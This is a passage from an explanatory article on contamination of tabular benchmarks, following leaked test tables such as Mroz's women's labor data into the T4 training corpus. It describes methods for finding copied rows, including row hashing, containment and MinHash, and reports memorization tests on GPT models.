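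The row number also reveals the answer, since none of the women after row 428 worked. The table is contaminated in the sense that T4 contains its answers, but a near-perfect score would be unsurprising even for a model that had not been trained on the survey.

### Other versions of the same survey

The data comes from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American household survey, and T. A. Mroz used it in a 1987 article on married women's working hours. At least five more R packages contain versions of it.

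One version accompanies Jeffrey Wooldridge's econometrics textbook. Mroz gave the data to Ernst Berndt of MIT, who passed it on, according to R Documentation's *mroz*. The table in the package UPG comes from carData, but its labels were changed to 1 and 0 and it gained a column for the intercept, a constant used in regression models, according to R Documentation's *lfp*. R Documentation's *Labor Force Participation* shows that the version in Rchoice also uses 1 and 0, and adds the logarithm of income. R Documentation's *Mroz* describes the table in the package causaldata as a lightly edited copy of carData's. One edit is that the label and both college columns are logical values (TRUE or FALSE in R), as *U.S. Women's Labor-Force Participation* (2024) shows.

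The Ecdat package renames nearly every column and calls the label "work". Two versions of its documentation contradict each other. *Mroz* describes the column as whether the woman worked at home, so a "yes" corresponds to a "no" in carData. R Documentation's *Labor Supply Data* describes it as the same as carData's label. If the first description is right, all the labels would disagree even if someone matched the rows by their values.

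| R package | Label | Children under 6 | Children 6 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sampleSelection (same names as the benchmark) | lfp, 1 or 0 | kids5 | kids618 |
| carData (same names as the T4 copy) | lfp, yes or no | k5 | k618 |
| Wooldridge's textbook data | inlf, 1 or 0 | kidslt6 | kidsge6 |
| Ecdat | work, yes or no | child6 | child618 |
| UPG | lfp, 1 or 0 | k5 | k618 |
| Rchoice | lfp, 1 or 0 | k5 | k618 |
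| causaldata | lfp, TRUE or FALSE | k5 | k618 |

A 13-word check would probably catch a serialized copy of Wooldridge's version. Its label and child-count columns have different names, but the columns from age to the husband's wage match the benchmark's in name and order. The same check would miss the Ecdat version because of its new names. It would also miss the three versions with carData's columns, for the same reasons it misses the T4 copy.

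The dataset is also described outside R packages. *Mroz's U.S. Women's Labor-Force Participation Data*, a codebook on the statistician John Fox's website, describes a plain-text file with the same eight columns as carData. R Documentation's *Mroz*, on the University of Auckland's website, is a copy of the carData description. All of these people were adapting a dataset for teaching or for their own software, not trying to evade a contamination check.

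When the training data contains many copies of a table, at least one may be verbatim, but a filter that removes only that copy leaves all the others. Even verbatim copies can remain if there are enough of them, because GPT-3's filter ignored any 13-gram that matched more than ten training documents. If a famous table appears in eleven documents in the same format, the filter ignores all of its 13-grams.

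### How often filters miss such copies

No study appears to have measured how many copied tables an n-gram filter misses. The closest evidence comes from *FlexTab* (2026), which trained a prediction model on about 300,000 public tables and used two methods to search them for 158 benchmark tables.

The first method computed a code for each row that did not depend on column names or column order. It flagged a benchmark table if at least 10% of its rows also occurred in a single training table, and it flagged eight of the 158 benchmark tables. The second method estimated how much of their content two tables shared. An AI agent then reviewed the three most similar training tables for each benchmark table, and the developers checked by hand every pair that the agent accepted. Together, the two methods found copies of 25 benchmark tables, including the first eight.

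Row matching therefore missed 17 of the 25 tables, or 68%, even though shuffling and renaming could not affect it. The developers mention that it can fail when whole numbers are converted to decimals, so that 3 becomes 3.0, or when columns are dropped. Any difference in the number of columns is enough, because the method compares only tables of the same width. For two of the 25 tables, the only copies the developers found lacked the target column, so those copies could not have revealed the labels directly.

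The 68% miss rate is for row matching. An n-gram filter's miss rate on the same 25 tables could be higher or lower. As the counts for row 728 show, an n-gram filter can still find a match when a column is dropped or a few numbers are rewritten, which row matching can't. But reordering or renaming the columns can make it miss a match. There are probably more than 25 copies, because the second method used at most 10,000 rows from each training table and the agent saw only three candidates per benchmark table.

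Researchers have begun to measure this kind of error for text. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) compares rules for removing test items from the data used to train models on problems with checkable answers. Two reviewers judged whether pairs of training and test items really matched, and the study used their judgments to estimate how many true matches each rule caught. The estimates cover only English-language mathematics, and only pairs that at least one of the study's own search methods had proposed, so a copy that every method missed would not count as an error. A similar study of tables would have the same limitation unless the researchers planted a known number of altered copies in the corpus.

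## Cases of leakage found in the T4 training corpus

The women's labor table is one of ten UniPredict benchmark tables that Gorla and Puduppully examined for contamination. Tabula-8B had its highest accuracy on these ten, between 98.8% and 100%. Gorla and Puduppully started with them because contamination there would most weaken claims that the model generalizes. They concluded that eight of the ten had some form of contamination, but the evidence varies a lot from table to table.

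### How the search worked

T4 comes as about 150 zip archives, called chunks, which hold millions of files. For each benchmark table, Gorla and Puduppully used three strategies to pick something distinctive to search for, rather than comparing every test row with every training row.

One method was to search for identifiers that few other tables would contain, such as Pokemon names, online course ID numbers or stock ticker symbols. Another was to search for combinations of values that would rarely occur together by chance and then compare the matching records field by field, as they did for the women's labor table. Where a task depended on a general fact, they searched for the fact instead of the test row. For example, if a table's target was the day of the week, they searched for records that contained both a date and its weekday.

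A targeted search like this can find contamination but can't rule it out. Gorla and Puduppully say they lacked the computing resources for an exhaustive search, but other teams might have them. Gardner and colleagues ran their filters over all 70 terabytes of TabLib in about four hours on a cluster of CPUs, and T4 is only 2 terabytes compressed. Deciding what counts as a match is the harder problem, because names, column order and number formats can all differ.

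The researchers also did not systematically examine lower-scoring tables, so the search had no comparison group. UniPredict includes several versions of the Titanic passenger list and the Pima Indians diabetes table, which are among the most widely copied teaching datasets. Tabula-8B scored 78.6% on one version of Titanic and 68.4% on one version of Pima. T4 probably contains copies of these tables too, so contamination may be no more common in the top ten than among lower-scoring tables.

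### The ten tables

| Benchmark table | Accuracy | Lift (points) | What the search found in T4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundesliga seasons | 100.0% | 41.2 | not counted as contaminated |
| Women's labor | 99.6% | 42.8 | all 753 rows with labels, under other column names |
| Udemy courses | 99.5% | 67.9 | not counted as contaminated |
| Peloton workouts | 99.4% | 78.2 | no rows, but a test date with its weekday |
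| Bitcoin price | 99.1% | 72.9 | rows with the closing price |
| Netflix stock | 99.0% | 73.5 | rows with the closing price |
| Bitcoin-USD | 99.0% | 70.7 | rows with the closing price |
| Pokemon | 99.0% | 85.0 | all 98 rows searched for, with labels |
| Yahoo stock | 98.8% | 73.1 | rows with the closing price |
| Tesla stock | 98.8% | 72.1 | rows with the closing price |

The eight cases are not independent, since five are price tables and two of those cover Bitcoin. Price tables also make up 11 of the top 20, though Gorla and Puduppully don't report searching for each of the others.

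The status of the Udemy table is unclear. Gorla and Puduppully leave it out of the eight, but a later analysis excludes it along with other tables that have "documented contamination". The task is to sort online courses into four subjects, which a language model can probably do from the course titles, according to a footnote. That is a reason to doubt the task, but it isn't evidence that T4 contains a copy of the table.

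A control model also did well on the two tables outside the eight, scoring 94.2% on Udemy and 97.2% on Bundesliga. The researchers built this model, which they call Alpaca, by fine-tuning Llama 3-8B on 50,000 general instructions that contained no tables.

### Price rows

Each price table has one row per trading day. The inputs are the date, the trading volume, and the opening, highest, lowest and adjusted closing prices. The target is the range, out of four, that contains the closing price.

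Gorla and Puduppully print two rows from the first Bitcoin table. They found the row for May 27, 2019 in three chunks of T4 and the row for April 20, 2021 in four. They also print one match for each of the other four price tables. All six test rows appear in T4 with the exact closing price. They describe the duplication as extensive but don't report how many price rows they searched for or what share they found.

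T4 contains only one table per content hash, but copies of a price table downloaded on different days have different hashes, even though they share nearly all their rows. Gardner and colleagues note that Tabula-8B was trained on each distinct table at most once, but a Bitcoin row that occurs in four distinct tables could still appear four times in training.

String checks should be able to find these rows, because the column names and values both match. Suppose a serialized T4 copy of the May 27 row has the closing price in its usual place, between the lowest price and the adjusted close. Without its label, the test row has 25 words. The copy shares the first 17, from "The Date" to the "The" after the lowest price, which is enough for GPT-3's 13-word rule. The last nine words also match as a run, so the 8-gram rule would match the whole row. GPT-4's three random draws would find a match about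 86% of the time. A hash of the complete row would also work if both files had the same columns in the same order.

All of this depends on the numbers staying the same. The rules can fail when the numbers are rounded to the nearest cent, as the previous section showed, or when a company splits its stock. The Tesla row in T4 gives a closing price of $377.49 for June 26, 2017. Tesla has since split its shares five for one and then three for one, and data providers usually rescale older prices after a split. A file downloaded now would therefore give about $25.17 for that day, and a search for the old price would miss it. That copy would also help a model less on the test, because the test's price ranges use the old scale.

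A model can answer these questions without having seen any copy of the data. In all six printed rows, the adjusted closing price equals the closing price, so the answer is among the inputs. The other prices are nearly as revealing. In the May 27 row, every price is between $8,668 and $8,908, which is inside the correct range of about $7,698 to $20,297. Gorla and Puduppully point out this shortcut and attribute the near-perfect scores to some mixture of memorization and leakage from the inputs.

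### Pokemon types

The Pokemon task is to predict each character's primary type, such as Water or Dragon, from its name, its battle statistics and a few other columns. There are 18 types, and always guessing the most common one gives 14.0% accuracy. Tabula-8B scored 99.0%, its largest lift on any table in the benchmark.

For the Pokemon table, Gorla and Puduppully searched T4 only for the 98 rows that Alpaca got wrong, roughly an eighth of the table, and found all 98 with the correct type. They say they limited the search to reduce false positives, since common Pokemon names also appear outside tables. It is not obvious why choosing these rows would reduce false positives, though they are the rows where Tabula-8B's advantage most needs an explanation.

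Finding all 98 rows in T4 does not show that T4 caused the advantage. If T4 contains the whole table, a search for any other 98 rows, including rows that Alpaca got right, would also have found them all.

A Pokemon's type is also a widely published fact. Llama 3-8B scored 67.7% with no further training, and Alpaca scored 88.2%. Much of the knowledge was therefore already in the base model, although Meta's undisclosed training data may have included the table.

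A string check would probably find direct copies of the file, because oddities like the missing space in "Zygarde50% Forme" make copies easy to recognize. But it would miss a fan page that lists Sharpedo as a Water type, even though that page reveals the answer as fully as a copied row would.

### The Peloton table

The Peloton table lists exercise classes, and the task is to predict the day of the week of each workout. One row describes a 30-minute ride with the instructor Ally Love on 11/30/2021, for which the correct answer is Tuesday.

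Gorla and Puduppully searched T4 for the table's workout IDs, timestamps and instructor names and found no matching records. Exact matching and n-gram checks would therefore mark the table as clean, as would a search that ignored column names and column order.

They then searched for records that contained both "2021-11-30" and "Tuesday", and found 844 of them in 24 chunks. None had anything to do with Peloton:

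| Source of the records | Matches |
|---|---|
| Power grid monitoring | 637 |
| Bus schedules | 91 |
| Transit delays | 38 |
| Mobile network measurements | 24 |
| Prayer times | 1 |
| Meal delivery | 1 |
| Other data with timestamps | 52 |

The 844 records come from far fewer separate sources. About three quarters are from power grid data, which has a time-block column, so a single day can fill many rows. The search covered only one date. Gorla and Puduppully did not report how many of the table's other dates appear in T4 with their weekdays, though the variety of sources suggests that many do.

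Even the date is written differently, as 11/30/2021 in the Peloton table and 2021-11-30 in the search. To use the T4 records, a model would have to recognize that both refer to the same day.

### Is knowing the calendar contamination?

Gorla and Puduppully call the Peloton case task leakage. They say in the paper that the task may amount to recalling dates and weekdays from training. Puduppully (2026) makes a stronger claim in the talk slides *A Tale of Two Audits*, writing that "the task is memorized even though no row is."

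It is reasonable to treat this as contamination because the training data reveals the answer, so a high score is no evidence that the model can find patterns in tables. A developer who searched only for test rows would miss the problem.

But calendar knowledge is ordinary, and a language model ought to have it. Removing it would mean deleting weekdays from news articles, schedules and logs, which would make the model worse at other tasks. It would also be odd to say that a person who knows the calendar has seen the test in advance.

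If the model recalls the weekday for individual dates, it should do badly on dates that its training data doesn't cover, and the benchmark score will overstate its accuracy on future workouts. If it instead calculates the weekday, it should do about as well on new dates, and the score is a fair measure of that skill. Calculation is at least possible, because a weekday follows from a rule, unlike a country's capital. The model could also count forward or backward from a date in one of the prompt's four labeled rows.

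Language models can do some arithmetic of this kind. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models with 49 prompts asking which day comes a given number of days after another. A Llama model got 86% right, a Qwen model 77% and a Mistral model 59%. This is weak evidence about the Peloton task because the intervals were at most seven days, whereas two workouts can be months apart. The researchers also considered only the models' scores for the seven weekdays.

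Adding 400 years to every date in the Peloton table could help distinguish recall from calculation. The calendar repeats every 400 years, or exactly 20,871 weeks, so all the labels would remain correct, but very few training records would contain the new dates. If accuracy stayed high, the model would probably be calculating. A drop would be harder to interpret, since a model might also make more arithmetic mistakes with unfamiliar years. Gorla and Puduppully did not report such a test.

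Whichever method the model uses, the table is a poor test of tabular reasoning, because the date alone determines the answer and the model doesn't need to learn how the columns relate to one another. Gorla and Puduppully recommend excluding such tasks from benchmarks, along with tasks that a model can solve by classifying text. This weakness in the test seems a stronger objection than contamination, because it would apply even if T4 contained no weekdays.

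### A control model without T4

If the date records in T4 explain Tabula-8B's score of 99.4% on Peloton, a similar model that never trained on T4 should do much worse. The controls appear at first to confirm this. Llama 3-8B scored 0.6%, and Alpaca scored 21.2%, the same as always guessing the most common day.

But a second control, Alpaca+Q, scored 94.2%. Its training data was the Alpaca instructions plus 10,000 rows from 20 other tables, all with numeric targets split into four ranges. The Peloton table was not among them, and none of the 20 tasks was to predict a weekday. The model card, *TLM Illusion* by ratishsp, Puduppully's Hugging Face account, gives the same description of both controls' training data. Neither control trained on T4.

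A model can therefore achieve most of Tabula-8B's lift without training on T4. Alpaca+Q achieved a lift of 73.0 points, compared with 78.2 for Tabula-8B. The date records in T4 might account for some of the 5.2-point difference, but so might Tabula-8B's much longer training on serialized rows.

The most likely explanation is that Llama 3 had already learned enough about the calendar, and learned from the 10,000 table rows how to answer this kind of prompt. The base model's score of 0.6% fits this explanation. Random guessing among seven days would be right about 14% of the time, so the base model was probably failing to give valid answers.

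The result weakens the claim that T4 explains the score, but it doesn't rule out recall. Llama 3's own training data must have included many dates next to their weekdays, so Alpaca+Q could have memorized them from there. The 844 records show that the answer to one test row was available in T4, but the control shows that a model could do well without them. Gorla and Puduppully use Alpaca+Q only to analyze tasks with numeric targets, so they include its Peloton score in their full table of results but don't use it in their argument about task leakage.

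Alpaca+Q also scored 96.8% on Pokemon, only 2.2 points below Tabula-8B. Here too, the rows found in T4 are much better evidence that the table was contaminated than that contamination raised Tabula-8B's score.

### Other searches of T4

Gardner and colleagues had already searched T4 for all 329 of their benchmark tables by comparing column names. They concluded that at most a third of the tables might be in the corpus, and considered this estimate cautious because tables with common column names can match by accident. For example, any company's price table could match the Tesla table, since such files usually have the same columns.

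However, that comparison misses copies with renamed columns, such as the women's labor table, so the true share could be higher or lower than a third.

*ConTextTab* (2025), which presents a prediction model trained on real tables, found no contamination in T4 from CARTE, a benchmark of 51 text-heavy tables. *Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings* (2026) describes the search method as string similarity matching on unique combinations of column names and cell values. This method can tolerate small spelling differences but could miss a copy with renamed columns or recoded values.

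CARTE may still be less contaminated than UniPredict. *FlexTab* searched its own training corpus with methods that ignored column order and found copies of only two CARTE tables, compared with 15 from TabArena, a benchmark of mostly numeric tables. Contamination rates can evidently differ widely between benchmarks, so eight in ten is not a reliable estimate for tables outside UniPredict's top ten.

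## Searching a training corpus for a table by its contents

Anyone with the training data can find reordered and renamed tables by comparing their values instead of their text. This takes several steps, most of them borrowed from database research. The women's labor table is a good test because its copy in T4 has different column names, a recoded label and far fewer columns.

### Rows as collections of values

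The program first writes every value in a standard form. It turns 77.0 into 77, converts all dates to one format, lowercases text, and replaces the different codes for a missing value with a single one. It can also round long decimals to, say, four significant digits, so that a Bitcoin price of 8674.072265625 matches a copy that gives 8674.07. Two versions of a number can still fall on opposite sides of a rounding cutoff, so a careful search also looks up the neighboring rounded value.

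Treating each row as a set of values then removes the effect of column order. But a plain set drops repeats, which loses a lot of information in tables full of small numbers. The T4 copy of row 728 has nine values, including the row number. If "no" becomes 0 and "yes" becomes 1, three of the nine are 0, and a set keeps only seven values. A multiset, which keeps repeats, is better.

*FlexTab* found copies of eight benchmark tables by matching rows. It converts each cell to text, hashes the text to a 64-bit number, and adds up the numbers in each row, keeping only the last 64 bits of the total, so the order of the cells doesn't matter. It then sorts the totals from all training tables with the same number of columns as the benchmark table and looks for each benchmark row's total among them. Different rows almost never get the same total by accident. Comparing 753 test rows with all 2.1 billion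 rows of T4 would produce about 0.0000001 accidental matches on average.

However, each total covers every column, including the label, so recoding the label or dropping a column hides a copy. Leaving the label out of the total handles recoded labels. To allow for one dropped column, the program could also compute the total without each column in turn, which adds 23 totals per row for the women's labor table. But the T4 copy lacks 15 of the benchmark's 23 columns, and there are 490,314 ways to remove 15 columns from 23. It also has a wage estimate that the benchmark lacks. Matching whole rows won't find a copy like this.

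### From rare values to exposed labels

A partial copy is easier to find through a few distinctive values. The program builds an index that lists, for each value, the training tables that contain it. It then picks search keys that occur in few tables. A single unrounded price is enough for the Bitcoin table. In the women's labor table, an income of 77 is too common to be useful alone, but a row that also has an age of 41 and three older children is much rarer. Gorla and Puduppully chose keys like these by hand, but a program with an index can choose them for every benchmark table.

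The program looks up a few dozen keys from different rows and keeps the training tables that contain several of them. To match each candidate's columns to the benchmark's, it pairs the rows that share a key and checks which training column agrees with each benchmark column across those rows. For example, kids618 would pair with k618 because both have a 3 in row 728 and match in the other paired rows.

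Columns with only two values need a looser comparison, in which two columns match if they divide the rows into the same two groups. A "yes" in one file may be a 1 in another, or a 0 if the column has the opposite meaning there, as may be the case in the Ecdat version of this table.

Finally, the program compares all the rows on the paired columns. It should report the share of test rows that have a match and, separately, the share whose match includes the correct label. The two shares can be very different. *FlexTab* reports 48 confirmed matches between a training table and a benchmark table, and in nine of them the training table lacked the target column.

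### Jaccard similarity and containment

There are two common ways to measure how much two sets, A and B, overlap:

Jaccard similarity = number of elements in both sets ÷ number of elements in at least one set

containment of A in B = number of elements in both sets ÷ number of elements in A

The benchmark's version of the women's labor table has 23 columns, the T4 copy has nine, and they share eight. Their Jaccard similarity is 8 ÷ 24, or 0.33, which suggests a weak resemblance. The containment of the T4 copy in the benchmark is 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89. Containment suits tables that share only some columns because the larger table's extra columns don't lower the score.

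The same applies to rows. Suppose someone merges the 753 women into a table of 100,000 people. The containment of the benchmark's rows in the merged table is 1, but the Jaccard similarity is 0.0075. Containment of the test rows in the training table is the useful measure for contamination because it gives the share of the test that the model could have seen. The program has to cut the rows down to the shared columns before comparing them, or no rows will match and both measures will be zero.

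### MinHash

Comparing every benchmark table in full with all 4 million tables in T4 would be slow. MinHash, which Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s to find near-identical web pages, replaces each set with a short list of numbers. It applies a hash function to every element of the set and keeps only the smallest result, then repeats this with, for example, 128 different hash functions, so a set of any size becomes a list of 128 numbers.

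For any one hash function, the probability that two sets have the same smallest hash equals their Jaccard similarity. This is because each element in the union of the sets is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the sets' smallest hashes match only if that element belongs to both. The share of the 128 hash functions for which they match therefore estimates the Jaccard similarity, with a standard error of at most 0.044.

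The program can avoid comparing every pair of lists by cutting each list into 32 groups of four numbers. It then compares two sets only if they agree on an entire group. If their Jaccard similarity is J, the probability of this is:

1 − (1 − J⁴)³²

This is almost 1 when J is 0.8 and about 0.33 when J is one third. For the merged table of 100,000 people, it is about one in ten million.

The elements can be whole rows, which works for nearly complete copies. For partial copies, a separate list of each column's distinct values works better, because it doesn't depend on column names, row order, or which other columns are present. Database researchers use this approach to find joinable tables, which can be combined using a shared column. It is practical for a corpus of T4's size. According to Gardner and colleagues, nearly all the tables in T4 have fewer than 50 columns, so the lists would take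 up roughly 200 gigabytes at most.

Research on joinable tables also has to deal with sets of very different sizes. In LSH Ensemble, a method from 2016, Erkang Zhu and colleagues group columns by their number of distinct values. If the program knows roughly how large both sets are, it can convert the containment it wants (C) into a Jaccard similarity:

J = C × size of A ÷ (size of A + size of B − C × size of A)

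The search can then accept a lower similarity for larger sets, but this fails when the set sizes differ too much. In the merged table, only one of the 128 numbers would match on average, which is too few to distinguish a complete copy from no copy. An index of rare values is more reliable for finding a small table inside a large one.

### Rows that match by chance

Comparing values can also produce false alarms. If the columns are independent of one another, the expected number of chance matches for a test row is:

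expected chance matches = number of rows searched × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here each p is the frequency of one of the row's values in the corresponding column of the searched data.

Five evenly split yes/no columns allow only 32 combinations, each with a probability of 1/32. Among 10,000 unrelated rows, each test row would have about 312 matches. Even an unrelated table of 200 rows would contain a match for about 99.8% of the test rows. A containment close to 1 is therefore not evidence of copying in this case.

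A few columns with rare values are enough to rule out most chance matches. Suppose each column has 1,000 equally common values. A test row with three such columns would have about two chance matches among the 2.1 billion rows of T4, and a row with four would have about 0.002. Real columns are often related, so the formula can underestimate the number of chance matches. For example, Bitcoin's daily opening and closing prices are usually close, so a row that matches on one is more likely to match on the other.

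Requiring many matches in the same training table helps when individual rows aren't distinctive enough. Suppose each of the 753 test rows has a 1% chance of matching something in an unrelated table. On average, 7.5 will match. *FlexTab*'s threshold of 10% would require 76 matches, which is about 25 standard deviations above that average if the rows match independently.

A threshold does not help with the five yes/no columns, because almost every row matches anyway. The program can instead count how often each of the 32 combinations occurs, since a complete copy has exactly the same counts. A copy that preserves the row order is even better evidence, because ten consecutive rows would match ten given rows by chance less than once in a quadrillion attempts.

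Comparing the labels is another check. In the women's labor table, 56.8% of the labels are 1, so two unrelated columns with that split would agree in about 51% of rows. In a real copy, the agreement should be close to 100%, or close to 0% if someone swapped the 0s and 1s.

### What the column-name search of T4 measured

Gardner and colleagues searched T4 by column name using two tests. The "fuzzy" test requires all of a benchmark table's column names to occur in a single training table, and the "strict" test also requires the two tables to have the same number of columns. The researchers did not pair up the columns, because checking whether names are present is much faster and some tables have hundreds of columns.

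| Benchmark | Tables | Flagged by fuzzy test | Flagged by strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPredict | 169 | 50 | 39 |
| OpenML-CC18 (classification) | 72 | 23 | 13 |
| Grinsztajn (mixed tasks) | 45 | 16 | 4 |
| OpenML-CTR23 (numeric targets) | 35 | 12 | 6 |
| AutoML Multimodal (free text) | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 329 | 102 | 62 |

The estimate of "at most one-third" comes from the fuzzy test, which flagged 31% of the tables. The researchers inspected flagged tables by hand and found many false alarms, though they note that it is hard to verify that two shuffled tables are identical.

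But 31% is an upper limit only if the false alarms outnumber the copies the test missed because of renamed or dropped columns, and nobody has counted either. The strict test also misses a copy with an added column, such as the row numbers some software writes when saving a file.

The search may also have covered only part of T4. The appendix describing the search gives the size of T4 as 1.55 million tables, while the rest of the paper gives 4 million. If the search covered only 1.55 million tables, it left out about 60% of the corpus.

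The strict test kept 78% of the fuzzy matches for UniPredict but 25% for the Grinsztajn benchmark. This may mean that a larger share of the UniPredict matches are real copies, which would make sense because that benchmark has more descriptive column names. Checking the values in the 102 flagged tables would show which of them are copies, but finding the copies that the tests missed would require a search by content.

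### Fuzzy matching, embeddings and language-model judges

Even after normalization, an exact comparison misses values that differ because of a spelling mistake or a small correction. Fuzzy matching accepts values that are close, such as names that differ by one letter or numbers within 1% of each other, but it also produces more chance matches. If the tolerance makes a match ten times as likely in each of four columns, the expected number of chance matches rises by a factor of 10,000. In the example with 1,000 values per column, it rises from 0.002 to about 21.

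No reasonable tolerance will match temperatures in Fahrenheit to the same temperatures in Celsius. But the conversion doesn't change how the temperatures rank, so once the program has matched the rows using other columns, it can compare the rankings.

A search can also compare embeddings of whole tables. *FlexTab*'s second search used Armadillo, a neural network that converts each table into a list of numbers. The similarity between two lists estimates how much the tables overlap. Reordering rows or columns doesn't change the estimate, but Armadillo's training covered only exact matches between values, so it may not recognize altered ones.

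These estimates were far too high to use on their own. The median estimated overlap between a training table and a benchmark table was about 14%, and almost every benchmark table had at least one training table with an estimated overlap above 50%. Many of these pairs turned out to be unrelated. Tables of numbers caused many of the false matches, since two large ones are likely to share many values.

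The developers therefore had an AI agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, review the 474 closest pairs. They confirmed 48 of these (about 10%) as copies by hand. They do not describe a similar check of the pairs the agent rejected, so it is unclear how many copies it missed.

A language model can use evidence that a comparison of values ignores. It might recognize that the columns k5 and kids5 both count young children, or that two descriptions refer to the same survey. But it makes mistakes, and these add up over many candidates. In the Olmo 3 study, the first judge accepted up to 5.5% of the texts that weren't duplicates. At that rate, a judge would accept about 23 of the 426 pairs that *FlexTab*'s developers did not confirm, so it makes sense to check its decisions by hand.

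### How developers of tabular models screen their training data

Tabular foundation models are general prediction models that take tables as input directly, usually without turning the rows into sentences. They predict labels for new rows from labeled examples, without further training. Some learn only from synthetic tables, and *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh et al., 2026) lists TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 among these. Such models can't have trained on benchmark rows, though *TabSTAR* (2025) warns that synthetic data can still be unintentionally biased toward popular benchmarks. Developers who train on real tables have to keep the test tables out of the training data.

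Garg, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe one of the more thorough procedures in *Real-TabPFN*. They continued training an existing model, TabPFNv2, on 71 tables from OpenML and Kaggle and tested it on 29 others. They only used training tables with more than 10,000 rows, because none of the test tables was that large. They then compared the datasets' IDs, names, dimensions and column names, as well as hashes of their rows and columns. Finally, they read the dataset descriptions to check that no test table was a sample of a training table or came from the same source. The size rule can't rule out samples, since a small test table may well be part of a large training table.

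Reading descriptions is practical at this scale because 71 training tables and 29 test tables make only 2,059 pairs, whereas T4 and its 329 benchmark tables make about 1.3 billion. Garg and colleagues say they kept their collection small to prevent contamination.

*TabPFN-2.5* (2025) extends the procedure to a later model, Real-TabPFN-2.5, and screens its 43 real training tables against the developers' internal benchmarks and TabArena. This screening doesn't rule out contamination from other benchmarks. The training list includes connect_4 and eye_movements, and CC18 and the Grinsztajn benchmark contain tables with nearly the same names. The list also includes BNG(breast-w), an artificial table that OpenML contributors generated from a statistical model of breast-w, a CC18 table of cancer data. Comparing row hashes would probably miss that connection.

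*TabDPT* (Ma, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on 123 OpenML tables. According to Tenachi and colleagues, its developers screened these tables against benchmarks by dataset name and content hash. Comparing column statistics could find some copies that pass both checks, because statistics such as a column's average don't depend on the column's name or the order of the rows. These statistics change if a copy contains only some of the rows, so the comparison has to allow for small differences.

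The training list in *TabDPT* includes ada_prior, a table of 4,562 rows and 14 input columns. It comes from a machine learning competition whose organizers took the data from the census table Adult. Adult is also part of CC18, one of the two benchmarks that *TabDPT* uses for testing. A search by content should be able to find the shared rows, even though the two tables have different names and sizes.

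Some related tables share no rows. Tenachi and colleagues point out that a new table generated from the same equation as an existing one, but given a different name, will pass both a name check and a content hash. One of *TabDPT*'s training tables, puma8NH, and one of its test tables, pumadyn32nh, come from simulations of the same robot arm. Whether this counts as contamination depends on what the test should measure. A model that has learned how the arm moves has learned something real, but its score is weaker evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar problem.

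*FlexTab* reports the 25 overlapping benchmark tables and examines whether the overlap affected the scores. *TabSTAR* instead leaves two competing models, TP-BERTa and CM2, out of its comparison. TP-BERTa had been trained on tables from *TabSTAR*'s test set. CM2 had been trained on more than 2,000 public tables from sources including OpenML and Kaggle, which, according to *TabSTAR*, compromises any later test of the model on those tables.

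## Asking a model to reproduce the table

Searching by content requires the training data, which most developers keep private. Without it, a researcher can only prompt the model and look for answers it would be unlikely to give unless it had trained on the table. Bordt and colleagues presented four tests of this kind at a workshop in 2023, and their 2024 paper applied them to 11 tables. They released tabmemcheck, a Python package that runs the tests on any CSV file.

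### The four tests

| Test | What the prompt shows | What the model must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Header | The column names and first rows, cut off partway through a row | At least the next row |
| Row completion | Consecutive rows from a random place in the file | The next row |
| Feature completion | A random row with one value missing | The missing value |
| First token | The same as row completion | The first token of the next row |

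All four tests treat the table as plain text in CSV format. Bordt and colleagues put a few solved examples from other tables in each prompt, so a chat model continues the file instead of commenting on it. They set the temperature to 0, which makes the model choose the most probable token at every step.

The header test cuts the file at random points in its second, fourth, sixth and eighth rows and keeps the model's best continuation. PyPI's *Testing Language Models for Memorization of Tabular Data*, an older documentation page for the package, gives an example with Meta's Llama 2 70B. The prompt contained the start of the Iris dataset and ended at "5,3.", partway through the number 3.6. The model continued with "6,1.4,0.2,Iris-setosa" and then wrote at least nine more rows without a mistake.

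The row completion test works in much the same way, but with rows from deeper in the file. The model must have learned the order of the rows, since nothing else in the prompt identifies the next one. The feature completion test gives the model every value in a row except one, so it doesn't depend on row order. The missing value comes from a column where values rarely repeat, such as the passengers' names in Titanic.

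The first token test is easier than row completion because it checks only the first token of the row. It works best on a table like Adult, whose rows are known to be in random order. On such a table, a model that has never seen the file can't do better than always giving the most common first token.

If a model correctly reproduces many values that are hard to guess, that is strong evidence that it saw the table in training. In the Pima Indians diabetes table, one column scores each patient's family history to three decimal places. The 768 rows contain about 517 different scores, so picking one at random would be right about once in 500 tries. The patient's age and blood pressure might help to estimate the score, but not to the third decimal place. GPT-4 gave the right score for 243 of 250 patients.

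The same count can mean much less for another table. Iris has many nearly identical rows, so a model could complete a few of them by luck. In a table of FICO credit records, GPT-4 correctly completed a row made up entirely of −9s, like many others in the file. InterpretML's *Testing Language Models for Memorization of Tabular Datasets*, the package's newer documentation, therefore gives no general pass mark. Bordt and colleagues judged each result by hand, considering how predictable the table was.

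### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced

Bordt and colleagues tested six tables that were on the public web before 2021 and five that were not. The second group included the 2022 Kaggle table Spaceship Titanic and two tables made from the 2022 American Community Survey. It also included the FICO table, which was older but required registration to download. The table below gives the counts for all six tables in the first group and two in the second.

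| Table | Opening rows | Random rows, GPT-3.5 | Random rows, GPT-4 | Missing values, GPT-3.5 | Missing values, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | yes | 194 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 238 of 250 | 236 of 250 |
| Iris | yes | 35 of 136 | 125 of 136 | not tested | not tested |
| Wine | yes | 16 of 164 | 84 of 164 | 77 of 178 | 131 of 178 |
| Diabetes | yes | 18 of 250 | 79 of 250 | 237 of 250 | 243 of 250 |
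| Adult | yes | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| California Housing | yes | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 1 of 250 |
| FICO | no | 1 of 250 | 2 of 250 | 2 of 250 | 14 of 250 |
| Spaceship Titanic | no | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 2 of 250 |

Both models reproduced the opening rows of all six older tables. They also reproduced random rows from four of them, but none from Adult or Housing. On Adult, GPT-4 got the first token right 27% of the time, about the same as the 26% it would get by always giving the most common token. The researchers found no evidence of memorization for the other five tables.

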